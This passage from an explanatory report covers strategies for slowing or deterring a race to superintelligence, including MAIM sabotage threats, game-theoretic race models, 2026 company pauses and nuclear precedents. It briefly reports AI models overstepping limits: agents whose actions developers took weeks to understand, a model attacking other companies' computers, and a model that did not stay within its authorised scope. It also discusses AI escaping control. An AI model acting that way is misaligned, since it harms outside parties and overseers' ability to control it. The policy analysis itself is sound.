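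The website If Anyone Builds It argues that states could monitor every relevant data centre as long as cutting-edge training takes more than 100,000 chips, but that this gets harder every month. It therefore proposes that governments restrict AI research as well as chips, and suggests making it illegal to publish or share certain research without government approval, though it describes its ideas as first drafts. One state could impose that rule on its own researchers, but it couldn't stop researchers elsewhere from making the same discoveries and publishing them.

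## Stopping a rival by force, sabotage or a decisive lead

Limits on computing power may delay a rival without stopping it. Haydn Belfield, who researches AI governance, imagines a government with convincing evidence that a rival will probably be able to deploy advanced AI within two years. He calls this the "rival AI deployment problem". The government can accept the deployment, seek an agreement before it happens, or try to coerce the rival.

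Acquiescence carries no immediate risk of war, but it lets the rival decide how carefully to test the system and what to use it for. Great powers sometimes accept changes like this, as when the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union to keep it from building an atomic bomb. But Belfield doubts that a leading state would stay passive about advanced AI, because such states tend to react strongly, and sometimes too strongly, to threats to their security or status.

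Coercion can mean sanctions, covert operations or military strikes, and other states have threatened Iran's nuclear programme with all three. A government can start coercing a rival without anyone's consent. However, sanctions and sabotage usually only delay a determined state, and a government whose sabotage fails must then give up or do something more dangerous.

An agreement would have to settle how the rival will show that its system is aligned and what it may use the system for. Most states could accept cancer research, but fundamental physics is harder to agree on because it could yield new energy sources or new weapons. Each side would also need evidence that the other was keeping its word, perhaps from inspections or from controls that require both states' permission to start a large training run.

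Belfield judges agreement the least bad option, mostly because acquiescence is unlikely and coercion could be catastrophic. He admits that nobody knows whether states could give each other enough assurance. If they can't, a government has to choose between acquiescence and coercion. He also assumes that the government knows how far its rival has progressed, though finding this out may be the hardest part in practice.

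### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for coercion is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no superpower will let a rival build superintelligence. If the rival loses control of the system, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it could dominate everyone else. On this view, other states will disable the project before it succeeds, so any state that understands this has little reason to start one.

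The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers hold back because the victim of an attack could still destroy the attacker. But nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens an attack before the rival has harmed anyone. The threats rise in steps:

1. Espionage
2. Covert sabotage
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants
4. Physical attacks on the same targets
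5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI

Hendrycks and his co-authors think that the great powers are already in this situation, whether or not they realize it. But the threat only works as a deterrent if rivals can detect a dangerous project and disable it. The state running the project must also believe that they would, and the resulting conflict must stay limited.

### Seeing a dangerous project

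The clearest trigger in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. A developer might run 10,000 copies of a system that works at 100 times human pace. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that nobody could tell when a project had crossed this line. Researchers hand over their work to AI gradually, and a model that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research, even if its developer didn't intend that. Developers can't reliably predict their own models' abilities, and a foreign government would have to judge them from a distance. A recursion might also move too fast for anyone to respond.

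In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. They also say deterrence does not need precise thresholds. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

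Vagueness works in that example because everyone notices when the power grid goes down. Automated research could look like ordinary business from outside, and in 2026 OpenAI took weeks to grasp what some of its own agents were doing. A foreign intelligence service might do better, since it would be looking for something specific, but relying on this would be risky when a mistake could start a war. MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which are easier to monitor. But that line would also hold back uses of AI that nobody fears.

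### Disabling it

*Superintelligence Strategy* makes a good case that a large AI project is hard to protect. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, yet spies and saboteurs could still get in.

A rival can't necessarily stop a vulnerable project, however. MIRI expects sabotage to cause delays, because a developer can resume from a saved version of its model. In the tabletop exercises that its analyst had seen, the American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued more slowly. In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

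Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM needs only to hold off the most destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to something more dependable. A state that insists on racing would also have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. This is a fair defence, but it makes MAIM a delaying measure, much like chip controls. MAIM would also weaken as better software let developers train the same model on fewer chips at smaller sites.

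### Making the threat believable

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND point out that a state threatened with sabotage loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or rivals destroy it, so it may as well continue and hope the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this point in their reply.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a project costs 1 unit, success would be worth 50, and sabotage works with probability *s*. A government that cares only about the average outcome will go ahead if

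(1 − *s*) × 50 > 1

so the sabotage has to work more than 98% of the time to deter it. If rivals also threaten a punishment worth 10 units for trying, the right-hand side becomes 11 and sabotage needs to work only 78% of the time. The numbers are invented, but they show why MIRI expects a state that can't guarantee successful sabotage to threaten broader punishment, which is more likely to lead to war. Governments often dislike large gambles, so a lower chance of failure might deter a cautious one. A government that thinks its survival depends on winning may not be cautious.

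The state making the threat also has to fear the response. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to some risk of nuclear war. If US leaders expect this, they will treat China's threats as a bluff.

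Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are judging MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation. They argue that fear of sabotage can deter a project even if nobody could prove who was responsible, and that a state can show it is serious by starting with small interventions. They also expect that once officials understand what superintelligence could do, they will see building it as an act of aggression. That may happen, but for now, as Wildeford and Delaney observe, most governments consider training a model normal and bombing a data centre outrageous.

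### Keeping the conflict limited

MAIM is safest when rivals can rely on covert sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect frontier projects to become much better protected against cyberattack. If that happened, rivals could threaten only physical attacks, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

For AI safety, a developer needs tight security to protect its weights from thieves and keep its agents off the internet. Under MAIM, the same security makes a missile strike more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to protect their weights from terrorists and other rogue actors, but a defence that keeps out a criminal gang may also keep out a foreign intelligence agency.

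Mazarr fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other's research for a moment of danger that neither can identify. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence, whatever doctrine states adopt. They have a point, since a frightened government might attack even if it had never heard of MAIM. But a doctrine can still make things worse. If two governments have spent years preparing to attack each other's data centres and telling their publics that such attacks are legitimate, each will find it easier to attack on poor evidence.

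### How much of MAIM is unilateral

*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as a way to achieve stability without lengthy treaty negotiations, because states only have to recognise that their projects are vulnerable. But the measures it recommends for keeping the standoff stable require considerably more than that recognition.

A state can spy on a rival and prepare sabotage by itself. It can also announce what would provoke an attack, but this works only if the rival understands and believes it. Beyond that, it needs the rival to cooperate by admitting inspectors, leaving its data centres exposed to attack and perhaps accepting a joint off-switch. If the two states promised each other not to fortify their data centres, that would be a negotiated agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such an understanding with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States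 and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that both would stay vulnerable.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this. They write that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty, but that more stable forms include verification and enforcement. They expect the threat of sabotage to give states a reason to accept both. MIRI calls the plan circular because a state would have to win inspections by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects, but would need the inspections to tell which projects are dangerous. The state could instead threaten something unrelated to AI, though the other side would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

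Espionage can supply some of the missing information, so the problem isn't entirely circular. Even so, fear of sabotage seems more useful as a reason to negotiate than as a substitute for an agreement.

### Winning first

A state could also try to build superintelligence well before its rivals, use part of its lead to make the system safe, and then use the system to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. If it worked, this strategy would reach more developers than any other unilateral one, because the winner could restrict all of them without their agreement.

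Dario Amodei proposed a version of this in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024. He wanted an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", in the words that Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, quote from him. He has also written that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI systems can help to make better ones. (Like other coalitions, an entente would be unilateral only towards the countries outside it.)

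Amodei still wants to deny China advanced chips, but his September 2026 plan emphasizes slowing down much more. Developers would then use a lead to take time to be careful, rather than to gain military superiority.

Other Americans still emphasise winning. In 2024 a congressional advisory body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's more recent summary: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

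### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. They argue that these same assumptions make racing self-defeating.

If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, a nuclear power has a strong reason to stop a rival from building it. The leading state's project would be hard to keep secret because it would need enormous data centres and thousands of people. Spies who got in could also steal the research and erase the lead, while a government whose spies were shut out might attack instead. That government might hold back if it thought it could win the race, but then the race would be close, and the leader would have no spare time for safety.

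The leader would also have to keep control of what it built. A state gains a decisive advantage only if its system improves so quickly that no rival can catch up. Such rapid improvement also leaves the least time to develop new control methods, and methods that worked on a weaker system may fail on a much stronger one.

Even if the leading country avoided war and kept control of its AI, a few people in one company or agency would hold power over their own country as well as its enemies. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far more likely. They doubt liberal democracy would survive, although protecting it was America's main reason for racing.

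They also give an example of why racing can still look sensible. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, while holding back carries a 20% risk that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control. Building then looks safer.

The example leaves out war, however. Let *x* be the chance that the American project provokes a war that is just as bad. The total risk of building is *x* + (1 − *x*) × 10%, which exceeds 20% when *x* is above about 11%. A verified agreement could also reduce the 20%. So the argument for racing depends on treating China's behaviour as fixed, but the American decision and any agreement between the two countries would affect it.

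An advocate of racing could argue that rivals may not understand the stakes. Wildeford and Delaney think that the United States might gain a decisive advantage if China failed to realise what was happening. Rendall and colleagues say that China doesn't yet appear bent on a race to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman reply that if rivals are unaware, the United States has no reason to race. This argument applies to a state that is racing out of fear, but not to one that wants supremacy for its own sake. Relying on China's ignorance would also be reckless while American officials talk publicly about winning.

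Katzke and Futerman's optimism about the alternative is easier to question. They expect a ban to be relatively easy to verify because a superintelligence project's size would distinguish it from civilian AI. MIRI's objection to MAIM applies here too, since ordinary commercial development could produce many of the same abilities. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that verification would get harder if developers could spread out training or use much less computing power.

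### Whether this is an arms race like earlier ones

MAIM and the decisive-lead strategy both assume that superintelligence could overturn the balance between nuclear powers. James Fearon doubts this in his contribution to the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues. To disarm a nuclear state, an attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all its weapons at once, with no chance to rehearse. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems off any network. Fearon therefore expects nuclear states to remain unable to invade one another safely, however unequal their AI. He worries more that individuals and small groups will obtain biological and other weapons of mass destruction.

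If he is right, the winner of the race couldn't impose safety on a nuclear-armed rival, and the rival would have less reason to attack first. But Karl Mueller warns in the same collection that a mistaken fear of being disarmed could still provoke an attack. He suggests that a state can discourage an attack by reassuring its rival, protecting its AI facilities or threatening retaliation. Threatening retaliation works poorly against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish.

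Sarah Kreps sees a closer resemblance to the early nuclear era. Between 1945 and 1962, uncertainty about each other's strength and intentions led the United States and the Soviet Union into repeated crises. AI could be worse, since nobody can count models from the air as they could count missiles. Kreps hopes that general AI would eventually help by predicting how a rival will interpret a move, but she concedes that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it.

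Miles Brundage stresses that, unlike earlier races, this one is being run by private companies under commercial pressure. He notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said in their policies that they might relax safeguards if competitors did. He predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. On that timetable, governments would have far less time to learn from crises than they had after 1945.

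### Preparing to withstand a rival's success

A state can also make a rival's lead less dangerous without trying to prevent that lead. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, at different speeds in different fields, so no single moment would give one country total control. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would also keep investing in AI, watch the other closely, and strengthen its infrastructure and cyber defences.

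*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise puts resilience ahead of winning the AI race or slowing it down. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that a country that limits the damage from accidents and misuse may gain more from AI over time than one that merely reaches advanced AI first.

Most of this preparation is unilateral, and much of it would be worthwhile whoever was ahead. Securing a hospital's computers, for example, helps protect it from foreign governments, criminals and runaway AI agents. The promises not to attack would be an agreement, but Mazarr doesn't expect them to work on their own, because the two governments don't trust each other enough.

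The plan is weakest if the change comes suddenly. Stronger hospitals and power grids might limit the damage from a series of growing threats, but would offer little protection against a superintelligence that had escaped everyone's control. Mazarr also recommends hiding and dispersing parts of the American AI industry so that a surprise attack could not destroy it. A Chinese official who had read *Superintelligence Strategy* could see that as preparation for a bid for dominance, and the dispersal would give inspectors more sites to find.

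## Whether one developer or state can slow down alone

A developer or a state can also slow down its own work without threatening anyone or asking anyone's consent. But a rival may use the time to catch up or pull ahead. Whether slowing down is worthwhile therefore depends on what the rival is likely to do and on how much anyone gains by racing while others hold back.

### Two games

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to restrain themselves or race, without knowing the other's decision. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

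| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A thinks B will show restraint with probability p, A's expected payoff is 4p from restraint and 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p from racing. Restraint is better for A when 4p > 1 + 2p, which means p > ½. At p = 0.7, A expects 2.8 from restraint and 2.4 from racing. At p = 0.3, A expects 1.2 from restraint and 1.6 from racing, so it races.

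Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone. If both developers hold back, neither wants to switch, and the same is true if both race. To hold back, A needs a good reason to expect that B will too, but it doesn't need a way to force B.

If the 3s become 5s, racing against a restrained rival has a higher payoff than mutual restraint. Racing then gives A an average of 5p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 4p, which is always 1 more than the 4p from restraint. A does better to race even if it is certain that B will hold back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both developers would prefer 4 each to 1 each, but trust isn't enough to make them choose restraint. A fine of more than 1 for racing would be enough, because restraint would then be the better choice whatever the other did.

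### Which game developers are in

The two games differ only in the payoff for racing alone, which depends on how dangerous the racer's own system is and how much the racer wants to win. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives an example with two countries in which the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and eventually 10% if neither rushes. You would rush if you expected the rival to rush, but if the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction.

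Whether a government prefers mutual restraint to rushing alone depends partly on how much it minds its rival leading. Suppose extinction is worth 0, survival in a world your country leads is worth 1, and survival in a world the rival leads is worth v. If neither country rushes, survival is worth the average, (1 + v)/2. With a 50% risk of extinction from rushing alone and a 10% risk under mutual restraint, rushing yields 0.5 and restraint yields 0.9 × (1 + v)/2. Restraint is better if v is more than 1/9, so only a government that thinks a world led by its rival is almost as bad as extinction would rush. But if your government thinks its own system carries only a 15% risk, rushing alone yields 0.85, and restraint is better only if v is above about 0.89. A government that is confident in its own engineers can therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma even if it only mildly dislikes its rival.

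*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the size of the danger makes no difference to the decision to go first. Each competitor compares going first with letting its rival go first, and both options carry the same risk of catastrophe, so the risk cancels out. This is right if the rival will certainly build the system and is just as likely to lose control of it. If the rival might hold back, the two options no longer carry the same risk, and the size of the catastrophe matters a great deal.

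*Against racing to AGI* starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which each state gets 3 if both hold back, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if only the other races. It then lowers the payoff when both race to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because a rival could deny the winner lasting dominance by stealing its model or sabotaging its project. It concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

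With those numbers, however, racing is at least as good as restraint whatever the rival does, and better if the rival races. A state with any doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore race. The paper uses its numbers only to rank outcomes, and notes that extinction could be much worse than a rival's victory, which would favour restraint. It takes no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, and describes such certainty as unrealistic, partly because a state that races makes its rival more likely to do the same.

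Trust therefore matters most in the stag hunt, where a government that assumes others will race can cause a race. In 2025, *Against racing to AGI* argued that no race to AGI had yet begun, since researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, many frontier models were open-weight, and governments invested relatively little. Rendall and colleagues add that the US government has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which it would be unlikely to do if it were racing consistently.

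Neither game fits a developer who doesn't believe in the danger. Carlsmith points out that such a developer may race whatever others do, and may not even want everyone to slow down. More rivals also make it more likely that at least one will race. Suppose restraint is the better choice only if every rival shows restraint, and each does so independently with a probability of 80%. With one rival, the chance that every rival shows restraint is 80%, above the 50% that the stag hunt requires. With five, it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so racing is the better choice.

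### A race with many teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race between n teams. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

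A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. But it would have won one race in n anyway, and the added danger in those races costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

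s = μ/(en)

so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, the three formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
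| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less enmity always reduces the danger. Adding teams usually increases it, but can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and if skill matters enough, adding teams makes a weak winner less likely. For example, with the importance of skill at μ = 5 and enmity at e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%.

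Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows where the others stand. When every team knows, the leader can be only as careful as its lead over the second team allows, so a close race is dangerous. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also links carelessness to competitive position, but in that experiment it comes from falling behind.

The information in the model is only about who is ahead, so the result is not a general argument for secrecy. The teams can't inspect one another's precautions or make their own restraint depend on what they find. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging projects and agreeing to take more care than competition would allow, and they warn that secrecy can make such agreements harder to reach.

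### What companies did alone in 2026

In February, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed the company's commitment to pause unilaterally. According to GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

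*Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes Anthropic's public explanation that if one careful developer paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Commenters on the LessWrong forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagreed about whether Anthropic's original approach had ever implied a pause regardless of what competitors did.

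Yet Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work later in the year, without waiting for each other. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this pause lasted two weeks and affected training meant for deployment, while the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and halted external cyber evaluations.

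OpenAI paused training again in September. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) explains that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

These decisions are more consistent with Anthropic's argument in February than they seem. A model that attacks other companies' computers is a liability to its developer even if every competitor keeps racing, so stopping it can be in the developer's own interest. The pauses were also short or open-ended, and each company decided for itself when to resume.

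Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next model is a better example of restraint for its own sake, since no incident prompted it. But delaying by about six weeks is a small sacrifice compared with promising to pause until it solves a safety problem.

### What companies made conditional on others

Under Amodei's three-step plan, Anthropic committed to outside evaluators regardless of what its competitors did, but it made no such commitment to limit the pace of progress.

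Altman agreed with the need to pace development and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). The response was quick and useful, but evaluators don't necessarily delay a model, and neither promise obliged a company to train more slowly.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence left speed out as well. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia committed themselves to four layers of oversight:

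1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. An independent board committee that oversees the results

The accord counts as a negotiated agreement, but it is voluntary, has no penalties, and doesn't require the companies to publish the audit results. In the working paper *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) uses a model to show why such an accord might not slow anyone down.

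In the model, three companies develop AI from the point where it can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they spend half their compute on making AI more capable, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Gan treats these figures as a scenario, not a forecast. A common rule that maximised the companies' joint payoff would cut capability research to 0.06% of compute, lengthen development to 69 months and lower the risk to about 6%.

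The companies don't slow down on their own because each weighs its own losses from delay against only part of the benefit. Gan sums the monthly rates of catastrophe into a "cumulative hazard". Acting together, the companies would accept another month's delay if it reduced this total by 0.0025. A single racing company would require a reduction of 0.083, about 33 times as much, because it counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates and because arriving later lowers its odds of leading the market.

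Gan attributes about 65% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule to competition for the market, averaging two methods of calculation. That share depends on the assumptions. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, competition accounts for 44%, and more than half of the difference comes from each company's disregard for the danger it imposes on the others.

The accord leaves both incentives in place. If it led every company to raise its safety spending from 5% to 25% of compute, the racing companies in the model would respond by putting all their remaining compute into capability research. The risk would still fall from 75% to 54%, a worthwhile reduction, but a common rule with the same safety spending would cut it to 4%. Gan doesn't estimate how well the audits would work. If Congress made the four layers compulsory, companies would still be free to choose their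 speed.

In this model, open publication could slow the race without a rule. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of advancing the shared frontier. But real companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

### Antitrust law

A company can stop its own training run without consulting anyone, but arranging a slowdown with competitors may violate antitrust law. That law forbids agreements between competitors that harm competition, for example by fixing prices or restricting output. An agreement to delay the release of better models could look much like a restriction on output, even if the companies made it for safety.

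Gan cites US Justice Department guidance that places qualifying research ventures and standard-setting under the "rule of reason", which means officials and courts weigh an arrangement's benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it automatically. Gan also cites a law firm's view that the White House accord's provision for regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns, although the accord's commitments are about safety controls.

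Under antitrust law, a common safety test would be easier to defend than a shared release calendar, which would be easier to defend than an agreement on prices. Gan's model supports treating limits on research differently from agreements on prices or output. But the model doesn't include prices or customer demand, so it can't show that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. Companies would have an incentive to present a commercially convenient delay as a safety measure.

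A government could avoid much of this difficulty by imposing the same limit on all companies, so they wouldn't have to negotiate one among themselves. Carlsmith is more optimistic about domestic regulation than about international restraint, because governments already have the means to make companies follow a common rule. He suggests making it illegal to proceed unless a neutral third party certifies that a system meets clear safety standards.

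### What one party's restraint achieves

The clearest benefit of unilateral restraint is protection from the restrained party's own systems. If one of the three companies in Gan's model cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. Most of this drop comes from the company's own systems, since the formulas imply that the risk would fall to about 61% even if its rivals carried on as before.

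The objection that rivals will fill the gap is therefore partly right. The two other companies still create most of the original danger, but in this example they respond to the pause by slowing down, from 50% to 35% of compute, rather than speeding up to take advantage of it. In other versions of the model, where the prize for winning is smaller compared with what every surviving company keeps, a small act of restraint makes rivals speed up. Nobody has measured which response is more likely in the real industry.

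Carlsmith distinguishes "burning a lead" from "dropping out of the race". A company that is a year ahead can spend part of that year on safety and still be in front, but if every company races to gain a lead, any lead may be small. A company that drops out accepts that it will fall behind. It can put more of its resources into safety research, but the danger from the companies still racing remains.

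Restraint also makes a developer's safety tests more useful. *Against racing to AGI* points out that a developer that can't stop gains little from a warning that the next model will be dangerous. Restraint helps safety research too, because halving the pace of development gives researchers twice as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

The evidence that one company's example changes others' behaviour is mixed. GovAI says safety frameworks like Anthropic's provided a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI quickly matched the promise on evaluators. But when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it explained that the industry hadn't reached the consensus on risks Anthropic had hoped for. Its example seems to have done more to spread disclosure and testing than a willingness to pause.

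Safety research may spread between states more easily than restraint does. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state wants its rivals to lose control of superintelligence, so a state that learns how to align AI has a reason to share the method, and others have a reason to adopt it. They compare this with the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing could also show a rival that the sharing state wants to avoid a race.

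One advantage of acting alone is that one country's research could make every country's systems safer without any of them slowing down. This works best for methods that add little time or expense. If a method requires months of extra testing, a state that fears losing the race has a reason to skip it, even if its rival has given it the instructions.

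## Evidence from nuclear weapons

Since 1945, governments have tried to stop others from getting nuclear weapons, often without anyone else's consent. They have kept designs secret, locked their own weapons, refused to sell materials and bombed other countries' facilities.

The hardest part of making a nuclear bomb is getting enough fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. One kind is enriched uranium. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share, usually with fast-spinning centrifuges. The other kind is plutonium, which forms inside a nuclear reactor.

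### The American monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. The US government tried to prolong its monopoly by keeping its methods secret and buying up the world's uranium.

The McMahon Act of 1946 wrote nuclear secrecy into law. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* says the bill originally offered some exchange of scientific information with other countries. That April, a committee added a "draconian" secrecy clause, according to Restricted Data's *Liminal 1946* (2013). Under the act President Truman signed in August, anyone who passed on "restricted data", which included civilian information, could face the death penalty.

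General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, wanted to secure uranium for his own project and keep ore from others, especially the Soviet Union (Nuclear Museum, *Combined Development Trust*, 2014). In a secret letter of 3 December 1945, he reported that the United States and its partners controlled 97% of output from the countries then producing uranium, but could never control all of it (Groves, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, 1945). Russia had poorer deposits, but he thought it probably couldn't use them "unless costs of production are completely disregarded".

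Stalin disregarded the costs. Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the uranium shortage significantly hampered the Soviet project, but Stalin could send prospectors across Central Asia, seize factories in Eastern Europe and sacrifice the needs of an impoverished population. He had spies inside the Manhattan Project. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the Soviet test, writes that intelligence on the American programme saved the Soviets a year or two.

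The Soviet crash programme took four years, compared with about three and a half for the Manhattan Project, which Gordin says no country has beaten since. The Soviet Union would therefore have needed several years even if nobody had tried to stop it. Denial probably delayed the Soviet bomb by between a few months and two years, but this is a rough guess because nobody can separate the effect of the uranium shortage from that of a ruined economy.

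American officials didn't know how long their nuclear monopoly would last. Late in 1945 Groves gave Congress estimates of up to 20 years, while several physicists who knew fewer of the secrets expected about five or six. Groves knew about the uranium monopoly and gave it too much weight. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, CIA analysts still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Gordin points out that this was easier to forecast than the arrival of artificial general intelligence, because the Americans had one rival to watch and already understood the technology.

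The secrecy also gave an ally a reason to build its own bomb. British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, but the McMahon Act cut Britain off from American nuclear information. In January 1947 the British government secretly decided to build a bomb alone. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, argued, "We could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly of this new development." Britain tested its bomb in October 1952, more than three years after the Soviet Union. Lasting nuclear cooperation with the United States resumed only in 1958, after Britain had built its own weapons.

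### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly in return for international control. The idea came from the State Department's Acheson-Lilienthal report, which proposed that an international authority own the world's fissile material. According to a history from Y-12, an American nuclear weapons plant, the report treated inspection of national programmes as a poor method of control.

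Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan at the United Nations, added punishments that no country could veto. The United States would scrap its bombs only after the new authority was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban nuclear weapons first and discuss enforcement afterwards. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes six months of debate in which neither side changed its position. On 30 December 1946, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission adopted Baruch's terms by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946). But the plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

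Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Stalin approved a proposal for international inspection bodies in November 1946. But his bomb programme had been running for over a year, and Gromyko concluded decades later that Stalin would never have given it up. The United States wouldn't give up its bombs first either. Its lead gave it something to offer, but also gave the Soviet Union a reason to catch up before agreeing to anything.

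A former adviser to the French delegation recalled in the IAEA Bulletin (1986) that in 1947 the Soviet Union proposed something very similar to the later Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the time that treaty was concluded in 1968, five countries had tested nuclear weapons.

### Locks on a country's own weapons

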